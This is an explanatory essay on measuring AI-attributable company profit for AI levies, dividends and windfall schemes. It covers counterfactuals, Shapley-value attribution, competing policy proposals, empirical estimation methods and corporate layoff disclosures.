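# Measuring the profit caused by AI automation for redistribution

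## What an AI dividend, levy or windfall scheme has to measure

An AI dividend is a regular payment to the public out of the money that companies make from artificial intelligence. Politicians, academics and AI companies have proposed funding one in several ways, including a tax on AI companies, a charge on the use of AI, a promise by companies to give away profits above some very high level, and a public shareholding. The usual worry is that if machines do work that people used to do, income shifts from wages to the owners of companies, and public budgets shrink along with wages. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026).

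Under each of these schemes, a law or contract has to specify how much a company owes for a given year, in a form that an auditor can check. The natural measure is the profit that AI automation caused, since that is roughly what people mean by sharing the gains, but companies don't record this profit separately. Their accounts show sales, wages, subscriptions and total profit, and AI may have changed several of these at once.

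### One income statement

An invented company answers customer calls for banks and has begun to use AI for the simple ones. The left-hand column below shows its results for the year in millions of dollars. The right-hand column shows what those results would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

| | With AI (from the books) | Without AI (unobservable) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
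| Goods and services bought from other firms | −30 | −25 |
| Value added | 70 | 75 |
| Wages and benefits | −50 | −58 |
| Depreciation of equipment | −8 | −8 |
| Interest on loans | −2 | −2 |
| Accounting profit | 10 | 7 |

Revenue is what customers pay. Value added is revenue minus purchases from other firms, and the company divides it between its workers and the suppliers of its capital. Accounting profit is revenue minus the costs that accounting or tax rules let the company deduct in the period, here $10 million.

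The rules in that definition strongly affect how much taxable profit a company reports. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) compares a business that buys a $500,000 machine with one that pays an employee the same sum over ten years. Under the 2025 US tax law, the first business can deduct the whole $500,000 in the year of purchase, while the second deducts the wages over the ten years. So a company can report unusually low taxable profit in the year it automates.

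Part of the $10 million is also the normal return on capital, which is the return investors need to supply capital at a given risk. If shareholders have $75 million in the business and could earn 8% elsewhere at the same risk, the normal return is $6 million. The other $4 million is economic rent, also called pure profit or excess profit. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing rent because doing so doesn't reduce the incentive to invest. They concede that rent is hard to distinguish from normal return in practice. In this example, the split depends on the 8%, which is an estimate and doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

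AI-attributable profit is the difference between a company's profit and what it would have been without AI automation. If the company made $10 million and would have made $7 million without AI, its AI-attributable profit is $3 million. This amount has no fixed relation to rent. A monopoly may have earned large rents for decades before it bought any AI, and another company may have AI-attributable profit while still losing money, because AI reduced its loss.

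A tax base is the quantity that a levy's rate applies to. Revenue, value added, wages, accounting profit and rent could each serve as one. AI-attributable profit is the only base that requires the right-hand column.

### Three places where the profit appears

The call center saved $8 million in wages and spent $5 million more on purchases, all of it on AI. It kept $3 million. The $5 million became revenue for the company that sold it the AI, which in turn spent much of the money on computing power. Profit from automating a single set of jobs can therefore appear at firms that sell AI, at firms that supply chips and data centers, or at firms that use AI to cut costs or sell more. (Adding up revenue across all of them would count some of the same dollars two or three times. Adding up value added would not.)

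The best-known companies that sell AI, the obvious targets for such a scheme, had little profit to tax in late 2026. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as saying that the company "remains far off from profitability". Whether Anthropic made a profit depends on the measure used. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and the charges for matching employees' charitable donations, the company had an operating profit of roughly $2.6 billion, a margin of 15%. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, which are loans that lenders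 can exchange for shares.

ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements made up $94 billion of the company's $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of the year. Such a charge tends to grow as a company becomes more valuable. A levy on net profit would have collected nothing from Anthropic in a period when its revenue grew thirteenfold.

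Much of what the AI sellers spend is revenue for their suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, contrasts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which profit from selling the infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. Those five also received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Their profit is easier to find than the labs', but it is mixed with profit from online shopping, advertising and office software.

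Income may shift further toward the owners of hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI eventually performs every essential task. AI software becomes abundant while the machines that run it stay scarce, so the share of income going to physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, approaches 100%. This result depends on the assumption that hardware and cognitive work are poor substitutes for each other. If the model is right, a scheme that covers only AI labs would become less effective over time.

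Then there are the users of AI, which could include almost any company. Wamhoff and colleagues think the effect is sometimes easy to see, as when a warehouse installs robots and dismisses hundreds of people. More often it is hard to see. A law firm with AI tools may hire fewer new associates without laying anyone off. A new company may use machines from the start for work that its older competitor once employed people to do, so there is no fall in its payroll to measure.

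A scheme aimed at AI sellers misses most of this. The seller's books show the $5 million that the call center paid but not the $3 million that it kept. How the two companies split the $8 million depends on the price of AI, which changes. If the seller halved its price, its revenue would fall to $2.5 million and the call center's gain would rise to $5.5 million, with the same amount of automation. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the call center faces strong competition, it may also have to pass the saving on to the banks through lower fees, leaving it no extra profit to report either.

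A seller can raise its prices to pass part of a levy on to users, who would then pay according to how much AI they buy rather than how much they gained from it.

### The proposals in late 2026

Ramzanali groups 34 taxes by who would pay them. The main proposals fall into about five kinds if grouped instead by what someone would have to measure. Some plans don't commit to one kind. For example, Tax Foundation notes that Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" leaves the mechanism open, and the options include taxes on the industry's profits or on its revenues. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* starts from the fact that profits move across borders far more easily than wages do. Several executives have offered to have their own industry pay, and Fortune (2026) collected some of these offers. The table's information on bills in Congress comes mainly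 from Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

Even a scheme that takes shares instead of money has to measure something to decide which companies it covers. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would apply to companies whose gross receipts from AI pass $200 million, as Leddy reported in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

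| Kind of scheme | What somebody must measure | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax or surcharge | Accounting or taxable profit; for an AI-only tax, also the part that comes from AI | Senator Kelly, as one option; Windfall Trust, as a global corporate tax |
| Revenue levy | Sales of AI services, or the receipts of data centers | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested 3% of revenue from model use (Fortune's report); Senator Ron Wyden, for data center operators |
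| Token or compute tax | Tokens (the units of text or other data that models process), computing power or electricity | Representative Greg Casar, for tokens; Representative Andrea Salinas, for data center electricity |
| Windfall commitment | Profit, and a baseline above which the obligation begins | Korinek and Lockwood, who favor voluntary "windfall clauses" as insurance |
| Equity stake | A number of shares, and a test of which companies count as AI companies | Senator Sanders, for half the stock of large AI companies; OpenAI, for a "Public Wealth Fund" |

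A profit tax limited to AI is the only scheme that taxes AI-attributable profit directly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) mentions two ways to set one up: companies could report the AI-attributable part of their profit, or the law could require them to put their AI activities into a separate subsidiary. The other schemes use a substitute that is easier to measure but is not the same as AI-attributable profit.

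### Accuracy and robustness

The first of two tests for any of these measures is accuracy, meaning how closely the measure follows what AI caused. Amodei's 3% levy would have come to about $510 million on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, if all of that revenue counted as revenue from model use. The company would have owed this in a quarter when it had an operating loss of $567 million. The levy is therefore quite a good measure of AI sold but a poor measure of the profit AI caused, and it gives no information about the profit customers made from AI.

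A measure is robust if the measured amount falls little when companies respond to the levy. If a measure yields M₀ while a company ignores the levy and M₁ once it has adapted, the fraction lost is (M₀ − M₁)/M₀. Suppose the call center and its AI supplier belong to the same group, and the group raises the internal price of the AI from $5 million to $7 million. The call center's AI-attributable profit falls from $3 million to $1 million, a loss of two thirds, even though its operations haven't changed. A levy on the supplier's revenue would collect more after the price increase, and a levy on the call center's wage bill would collect the same amount. Robustness depends on how companies respond, so any estimate of it has to specify the response.

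Faivre and Cen describe responses that require even less effort. Companies that owe tax on "AI-related activities" may relabel those activities, and companies taxed as AI firms may split into several specialized firms. Both changes are only on paper. A company can also lower the measured amount by actually using less AI, which has different consequences for workers and output.

A more accurate measure of AI-attributable profit tends to leave more room for argument than a cruder one, because it needs an estimate of what the company would have earned that year without AI. The company knows far more about that than any auditor does.

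### What the money is for

How precisely a scheme must measure AI profits depends on whether it aims to raise revenue, share gains or slow automation, which the debate often conflates. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that raising revenue conflicts with slowing automation. A tax that sharply cuts the use of AI destroys its own base, so one that raises a lot of money has probably not slowed AI much.

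A government that only wants revenue needs a large tax base that stays in place, and doesn't need to know what AI caused. Finding a large enough base is difficult. The Congressional Budget Office expects US payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes to raise $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Corporate tax receipts would have to rise by about 45% to replace even a tenth of the payroll tax revenue. Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income more fully across the economy than single out AI, and their case looks strong when the aim is revenue.

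Sharing the gains from AI is more demanding, because the measure has to track them to everyone who receives them, including users. Errors that cancel out across companies would leave the total about right, but each company still has to accept its own bill, and how much an error costs it depends on the rate. Suppose an official estimates the call center's AI-attributable profit at $6 million when it is really $3 million. A 5% rate would overcharge the company by $150,000, while a 50% rate would leave it owing $3 million, everything it gained from AI.

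If the aim is to slow automation, profit barely matters. Faivre and Cen argue that the base of a corrective tax should track the harmful activity as closely as possible and be something the company can reduce. Here, the charge would rise when the call center replaces a worker and stay the same when AI helps a worker do the same job better, whether or not the company makes any money. Robustness also means something different for such a tax, because its sponsors want the base to shrink, provided it shrinks because companies kept workers on. An auditor would have to distinguish those companies from ones that only renamed their software.

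## What it means to say that AI caused a profit

The call center's AI-attributable profit of $3 million is the difference between its profit with AI automation and the profit it would have made without it. Nobody can observe the second amount, because it belongs to a situation that didn't happen, which economists call a counterfactual. "Without AI automation" could mean that one company lacks AI while everyone else has it, or that nobody has it. Both readings are reasonable, and under competition they can give very different amounts of AI-attributable profit.

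### An insurer and its rivals

A hypothetical insurer starts using AI to process claims and cuts its payroll by $100 million a year. It pays an AI vendor $20 million and spends $15 million connecting the AI to its own systems, so its profit rises by $65 million. Its rivals then do the same, and as their costs fall, they lower prices to compete for customers. The insurer has to lower its prices too, which reduces its premium income by $50 million.

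The table gives the insurer's yearly profit in millions of dollars, compared with a world where no insurer has AI. It assumes that competition from rivals that use AI costs the insurer $50 million whether or not it has AI itself.

| | Rivals have no AI | Rivals use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer has no AI | 0 | −50 |
| Insurer uses AI | +65 | +15 |

Adopting AI raises the insurer's profit by $65 million whether or not its rivals have it. If they don't, its profit rises from zero to $65 million, and if they do, a $50 million loss becomes a $15 million profit. The $65 million is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to buy AI. But when its rivals also have AI, the insurer is only $15 million better off than in a world without AI, and the other $50 million goes to its customers.

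A levy has to use one figure or the other. At a rate of 25%, the $65 million figure produces a bill of $16.25 million, which is more than the insurer has gained since before AI, while the $15 million figure produces a bill of $3.75 million. Summed across ten identical insurers, the larger figure also gives a total of $650 million in AI-attributable profit, although together they earn only $150 million more than they would in a world without AI. The smaller figure is awkward because an insurer that refused to adopt AI would be $50 million worse off as a result of AI, so a levy applied consistently would have to include a refund for it.

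Researchers can estimate the $65 million by comparing companies that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. This comparison misses the $50 million, because the companies that did not adopt have lost that income too. Estimating what would have happened without AI is harder, because once a whole industry has adopted it, there are no companies without AI left for comparison. The estimate also becomes more speculative every year. By 2035, researchers would largely have to guess how an insurer would have processed claims without AI, and whether it would have moved the work abroad.

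As with the call center, several parties share the saving on wages. Even a levy based on a perfect measure of the insurer's gain, compared with a world without AI, would therefore apply to only $15 million of the $100 million.

### How much customers end up with

The $50 million that the insurer's customers save is an invented number, and the real split depends on how hard companies compete. Some early evidence suggests that customers get part of the gain. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels), published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), finds that US industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labor and materials. BEA's *Research Spotlight* reports that prices in these industries grew about 2% a year more slowly in 2022–2023. This is a correlation between industries that differ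 in many other ways, over a period when most companies had barely started using generative AI.

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, expects the same thing, though a bank has an obvious interest in saying so. He told analysts that AI was not yet a big driver of efficiency but that later gains "will eventually be passed on to the customer", according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan's Dimon Bets on Tech and AI as Apple Card Buildout Begins*.

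Cheaper AI can lower the profits of the companies that use it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models companies that adapt a supplier's AI model and sell products built on it. When computing is expensive, a fall in its cost reduces their profits because cheaper adaptation leads them all to spend more on quality to keep up with each other. The supplier may also raise its price for running the model. Further falls raise the companies' profits only once computing is already cheap.

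The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), in which the economist William Nordhaus put it at about 2.2% of the total value that innovation created. "Schumpeterian" profits are the profits companies make by keeping part of the return from an innovation. Nordhaus modeled an innovation as a fall in production costs, with the innovator keeping whatever part of the fall isn't passed on to customers through lower prices. He used data on productivity, prices and profits in the US non-farm business economy from 1948 to 2001 to estimate what share of the fall in costs companies had kept.

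Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept around 7% of the gain at first, and he judged that this advantage then faded by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. If an innovation saves $100 a year forever, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third and so on. With future money discounted at 9% a year, the innovator's income is worth about 2.2% of the total savings. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimates to major industries and again concluded that innovators kept a minuscule fraction of the gain.

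The 2.2% depends on how quickly the innovator's advantage fades. If it fades at 5% a year instead of 20%, the same calculation puts the innovator's share at about 4.5%. The estimate is also an average over all technical progress, including improvements that anyone could copy the next day, and it covers only the years up to 2001. A few AI companies with models that are hard to match could keep far more. Because the estimate covers the whole life of an innovation across the economy, it can't be used to work out what one company owes for one year. Still, if AI turns out anything like earlier technologies, most of its value will never appear in any company's profit, however well that profit is measured.

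### Profit with two causes

AI seldom earns money by itself. The insurer's system works because it can draw on millions of old claims and on staff who know which ones were fraudulent. So even after the comparison world is settled, someone has to decide how much of the $65 million came from the AI and how much from the old claims and the staff.

Lawyers have long used the but-for test, under which an act caused a result if the result would not have happened without it. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a standard case where the test fails. Two people carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so on a strict reading of the test, neither person caused the loss. The same problem would arise if an insurer licensed two AI models that could each do all the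 work. Removing either one would leave profit unchanged, so under the test neither model caused any of it.

When inputs depend on each other, the test attributes too much profit to them instead of too little. Suppose the insurer's data could have earned $20 million with ordinary software, which the insurer had never tried, and the AI model would have earned nothing without the data. Together they earn $65 million. Removing the model lowers the profit by $45 million and removing the data lowers it by $65 million, so the test attributes $110 million to the two inputs when they earned only $65 million. A levy on AI alone could still use the $45 million figure. But if the people whose records make up the data also had a claim on the profit, measured by the same test, the two claims together would exceed the profit.

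The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one adds, and averages over every possible order. In millions of dollars:

| | Model | Data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model added first, then data | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Data added first, then model | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley value) | 22.5 | 42.5 | 65 |
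| Removing each input in turn | 45 | 65 | 110 |

For *n* inputs, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of input *i*:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. V(S) is what that set earns, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the set's earnings. With two inputs, both fractions are one half.

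According to *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025), this is the only method that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Inputs that contribute equally get equal shares. An input that never adds anything gets nothing. If the total has two parts, dividing each part separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the total. These conditions are attractive for a tax, but the method leaves several choices open, and each one changes the model's $22.5 million figure.

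One is the order in which the inputs arrived. The insurer had its data for decades before it had a model, so an average that includes the order "model first" counts a case that never happened. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) develops a version of the average for AI production that accounts for which inputs came before others. Counting only "data first" doubles the model's share to $45 million.

The result also depends on what "without the model" means. *AME* (2026), a proposal for dividing the income from AI-generated images, gives a base model no value by itself because nothing directs it. But when data and a builder's effort are present and the model is missing, the method substitutes a default model, such as an older version of Stable Diffusion. The insurer could likewise say that without its vendor it would have used a free model. If its data would have earned $50 million with the free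 model, the paid model's share drops to $7.5 million.

The shares also depend on the number of inputs, which companies can change on paper. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, take two data providers whose data are worthless apart. Each gets half. If one provider splits its data between two names, and all the pieces are still necessary, there are three equal contributors and the splitter collects two thirds. With ten names it would collect ten elevenths. They prove that no method can pay every apparent contributor its exact Shapley share and also make this kind of splitting unprofitable.

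Suppose the insurer moves its claims records into one subsidiary and its customer records into another, and neither set can earn anything without the other. The Shapley value then assigns $25 million to each subsidiary and $15 million to the model. A levy on the model's share loses a third of its base, even though the insurer processes claims as it did before.

One defense, from Burnat and Davidson, is to group contributors that appear to be the same and calculate shares for the groups. In their tests on synthetic data, this removed the gain from submitting copies and near-copies. But a contributor that splits into non-overlapping parts leaves no duplicates to detect, so the defense needs outside knowledge of who owns what. Tax authorities are fairly well placed to handle this, since they can treat companies under common ownership as one. Lee and colleagues instead value each data point separately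 and add up the values, so regrouping the data doesn't change the total. This works for data, which come in natural units, but it isn't clear what the smallest unit of a claims department's know-how would be.

A more basic obstacle is that the calculation needs V(S) for every combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* reduces the work by sampling 64 random orders and retraining a small stand-in model for the combinations that come up. But an insurer can't rerun its year without its claims records, or without its fraud team. It observes only the combination it used and has to estimate the rest.

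### A formal definition and three proxies

Another approach is to define the gain at the level of tasks. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, does this in a model of the whole economy. His net automation rent is

Π = w(L − H) − Φ − τa

Here L is all the work in production, including the automated part, H is the work that people do for pay, and *w* is the wage for a unit of work. So w(L − H) is what the automated work would have cost in wages. Φ is the cost of adopting the automation, and τa is any tax on it, where *a* is how much the company automates. For the insurer, with no tax, the rent is 100 − (20 + 15), or $65 million.

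The formula has no term for the lower premiums, so it matches the comparison with not adopting. It also leaves out extra output. In the scenario where Bayraktar assumes that AI raises productivity strongly, output is 44% higher than without automation and household consumption is 18% higher, yet the net automation rent is negative. Companies in the model automate anyway because they also count the productivity gain. A levy on the rent would collect nothing in that economy, where automation does the most good. (Bayraktar chose the numbers behind the scenario to show what is possible and does not offer them as a forecast.)

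He proposes that an actual surcharge cover only large companies or groups with substantial income from AI-related assets. It would use a proxy for the rent, so that the government need not classify every task as automated or not. He suggests three possible proxies: profit or markups above a benchmark from before adoption, above-normal returns on AI-intensive intangible capital, and a formula based on AI-related capital spending and unusually high operating margins.

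If nothing else has changed, the pre-adoption benchmark gives $15 million for the insurer, which is the rise in its profit since adoption. This is less than a quarter of the $65 million under Bayraktar's own definition, because the benchmark includes the fall in premiums, which the definition leaves out. The benchmark also reflects any other changes since adoption, such as a year with few storms.

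Calculating the return on intangible capital requires valuing the insurer's software, data and know-how, much of which never appears on its balance sheet. The formula involves less guesswork. If the insurer earned $80 million above an ordinary margin and AI made up a quarter of its capital spending, a simple version would attribute $20 million of that profit to AI. But the insurer pays its vendor a yearly fee, also $20 million, which is probably not capital spending, so a company that rents its AI would look much less automated than one that builds it. Bayraktar doesn't test the proxies on company accounts, and says that implementing the surcharge would require a measurable rent base.

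### Settling for a convention

A supporter of a levy can accept all of this and reply that tax law rarely depends on knowing the true causes. No one can observe how much of a machine wore out in a given year, so the law sets a schedule for deducting its cost. Digital services taxes apply to revenue because it is harder for companies to move than profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) similarly recommends a levy on AI revenue for the United Kingdom. In its simulation, ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from AI's owners because companies pay them through deductible license fees. On this view, a rule can be good enough even if it gets the causes wrong, provided that companies know it in advance and it treats similar companies alike.

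Liability law has conventions for dividing damages among causes that can't be separated. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, cite the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules that presume equal shares when several activities probably contributed to some damage and nobody can determine how much each caused. Equal shares would give the insurer's model and data $32.5 million each. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that a Shapley value with weights for the parties reproduces this two-step process.

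The reply is convincing that some convention is needed, but its comparisons with depreciation and split damages make its case look stronger than it is. A depreciation schedule mostly affects when a company deducts the cost of a machine. The deductions add up to the invoice price over the machine's life, so an error in one year reverses in another. If a convention assigns the insurer $65 million instead of $15 million, no later year corrects the error, and there is no invoice to check the total against. Courts that split damages equally also do so after the event, when the parties can no longer change what they did, but companies that face a levy every year can learn the rule and adjust to it.

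Conventions also differ in what an auditor has to know to apply them. An auditor needs the sales ledger for a tax on revenue and old accounts for a pre-adoption benchmark. The Shapley value requires the earnings of combinations that never existed, and a law adopting the method would not supply those figures. Equal shares require only a list of causes and a total to divide, but the insurer's total is either $65 million or $15 million, depending on which world the law uses for comparison.

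## What company data and company statements reveal

Any levy on AI-attributable profit requires an estimate of that profit for each company that owes the levy. Researchers could estimate it from data on thousands of companies, or each company could report its own. But so far, researchers have mostly studied jobs, pay and productivity, and companies have mostly reported layoffs and revenue.

### Comparing adopters with other companies

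The most common research design compares companies that adopt AI with similar companies that don't, over time. Suppose profit margins (profit as a share of revenue) rise from 8% to 11% at the adopters and from 8% to 10% at the others. Economists subtract the second rise from the first, a method known as difference-in-differences, and attribute the remaining one percentage point to AI. This estimate is correct only if the adopters' margins would also have risen by two points without AI.

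Comparing the profits of companies that adopt AI with those of other companies is often a doubtful way to measure the profit AI causes. Adopters tend to be larger even before they buy any AI, with more data and more cash to spend on projects that may fail, so their profits might have grown faster anyway.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large US companies from 1 (little or no AI) to 5 (the most advanced use) and compares their net profit margins from 2016 to 2025. Outside the technology sector, companies scoring 5 had margins 12.6 percentage points higher than companies scoring 1. Companies scoring 2 or 3 had margins 2 to 3 points lower than those scoring 1, perhaps because they were paying for AI that hadn't yet earned anything. When the study compares only companies in the same sector and year, the differences among scores 1 to 4 are no longer statistically significant, but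 companies scoring 5 still have higher margins.

A gap of 12.6 points is too large to be the effect of AI alone, since many big companies have a total net margin of about that size. Much of the gap probably arises because very profitable companies can afford to build AI deeply into their work.

Competition can also distort the comparison, even between companies that were identical at the start. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied this with an older technology, industrial robots, in *Competing with Robots*. Among about 55,000 French manufacturers, they identified 598 that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters expanded and hired more people, but their competitors shrank, and industries with more robot adoption lost jobs overall.

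The French study measured output and jobs, but the same problem can arise when measuring profit. If an adopter gains $10 million, partly by taking customers from a rival that loses $6 million, difference-in-differences gives an effect of $16 million because, as with the insurer, the comparison counts the rival's loss as part of the adopter's gain.

Some of the best evidence on generative AI concerns payrolls in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official employment records. Most employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots, but the updated version of the paper finds no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and rules out effects larger than 2% after two years. This holds even at workplaces that invested heavily and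 for workers who said they had gained a lot. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) adds that new AI-related tasks were widespread, so work was changing without a change in pay.

If these employers weren't cutting pay or hours, they weren't yet saving money the way the call center did. They could still have earned more by getting better work for the same pay, which payroll records wouldn't show. The surveys also date from late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents that complete whole tasks were in wide use, so the result doesn't establish how AI affects payrolls in late 2026.

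### Using exposure to AI

Researchers also compare companies by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work it could do, based on the jobs they had before the technology arrived. A company didn't choose its old mix of jobs with chatbots in mind, so its exposure is less likely than its adoption of AI to reflect good management or spare cash.

More exposed companies are more likely to adopt AI, but not all of them do. To get the return to adoption, researchers divide the difference in results between two groups by the difference in their adoption rates:

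return to adoption = (Y₂ − Y₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Here Y is a group's average productivity and p is the share of its companies that use AI. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) tests the method on simulated companies in five groups, from least to most exposed. The returns in the table compare each group with the one above it.

| Exposure group | Share using AI | Productivity relative to group 1 | Return to adoption | Standard error |
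|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 31.7% | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 49.2% | 0.0135 | 0.077 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 61.6% | 0.0171 | 0.029 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0.0266 | 0.107 | 0.607 |
| 5 (highest) | 77.0% | 0.0247 | −0.029 | 0.635 |

Between groups 1 and 2, adoption rises by 17.5 percentage points, and dividing 0.0135 by 0.175 gives a return of 0.077. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, is less than half the estimate. Between groups 4 and 5, adoption rises by only 6.5 points. Dividing by a smaller number magnifies any error, and the standard error is more than 20 times the estimate.

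The study recommends using three larger groups instead of five, which would help. But the method works only if some companies are well behind others in using AI, and that may not last. Roughly 70% of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia have adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. By the time a levy is in force, adoption may differ too little between companies for the method to work, unless researchers can measure how intensively each company uses AI.

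### Share prices and executives' estimates

Share prices give a separate figure for each listed company. If a company worth $50 billion rises 3% on the day of some AI news while the market rises 1%, researchers attribute the extra 2%, or $1 billion, to the news. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang used this approach in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023) to study the release of ChatGPT. In the period after the release, companies whose workers did jobs that generative AI could help with or take over earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than less exposed companies.

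The $1 billion is investors' estimate of what all the extra future profit is worth today. It doesn't show how much of that profit arrives in any one year, and investors may be wrong about the total. Subtracting the market's rise also removes any effect that AI has on all companies together. The company often decides when to announce its AI plans and how to describe them, so it can influence the measurement.

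Executives know more about their own companies than investors do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the same four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their company's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees, by contrast, expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

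Effects of this size would be hard to detect in a company's profit. On a payroll of $500 million, a 0.7% cut saves $3.5 million a year, and exchange rates or the loss of one customer can easily change a large company's profit by more than that. The executives also had no financial stake in their answers. If the same questions appeared on a tax return, every respondent would have a reason to choose "no effect", which is already the usual answer.

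### From an average to one company's bill

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) estimates an effect on profit itself. It predicts how many AI devices each company has, using a statistical method meant to remove the influence of profit on AI, then relates the predicted number to the company's profit margin. The table uses these estimates to show what a company with $100 million of revenue and one additional AI device would owe under a 25% levy. The 95% range is the usual margin of error, about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

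| Companies in the estimate | Rise in profit margin per device | Bill | 95% range for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 points | $450,000 | $58,000 to $842,000 |
| Large | 1.0 point | $250,000 | −$44,000 to $544,000 |
| Small | 0.7 points | $175,000 | −$462,000 to $812,000 |

On the estimate for all companies, the highest bill in the range is more than 14 times the lowest. On the estimate for small companies, the tax authority couldn't be sure whether the company owed money or was due a refund. These ranges are also probably too generous to the method, because none of the profit estimates remains statistically significant when the study estimates all its equations together. (The effect on output per worker at small companies does hold up.)

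More data would narrow the 95% ranges but wouldn't make the bills fair, because the ranges only describe uncertainty about the average company. Suppose AI earned $4 million for each of 500 companies and nothing for another 500. With enough data, researchers could estimate the average gain of $2 million almost exactly. A levy based on that average would still charge 500 companies for $2 million they never gained and leave half of each other company's gain untaxed.

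An average could still be useful for setting a rate. If good studies found that AI accounted for about a tenth of an industry's profit, a government could set a surcharge on the whole industry's profit to match. Companies that had never used AI would pay it too, and could reasonably object.

### Layoff notices

If outsiders can't work out how AI affected a company, the law could require the company to report it. New York has tried this with layoffs. Since March 2025, employers filing the state's mass-layoff notice have had to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer who answers yes must then select the technology, such as AI or robots (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

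Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* reports that more than 160 companies had filed notices by the end of January 2026 and none had ticked the box. National Law Review found the same a little over a year after the change. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), dated December 3, 2026, also reported no notice citing AI, but its statement refers to the first year.

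Companies have been more willing to attribute job cuts to AI in public. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 142,393 US cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all cuts.

The two counts cover different things, since New York's notices concern only large layoffs in one state and the count of more than 160 companies mostly predates the rise in 2026. But if AI had contributed to layoffs at even 3% of those companies, and the companies' reasons were unrelated to one another, the chance of finding no AI-related layoffs among 160 honest answers would be below 1%. Some employers probably left the box empty when they should have ticked it.

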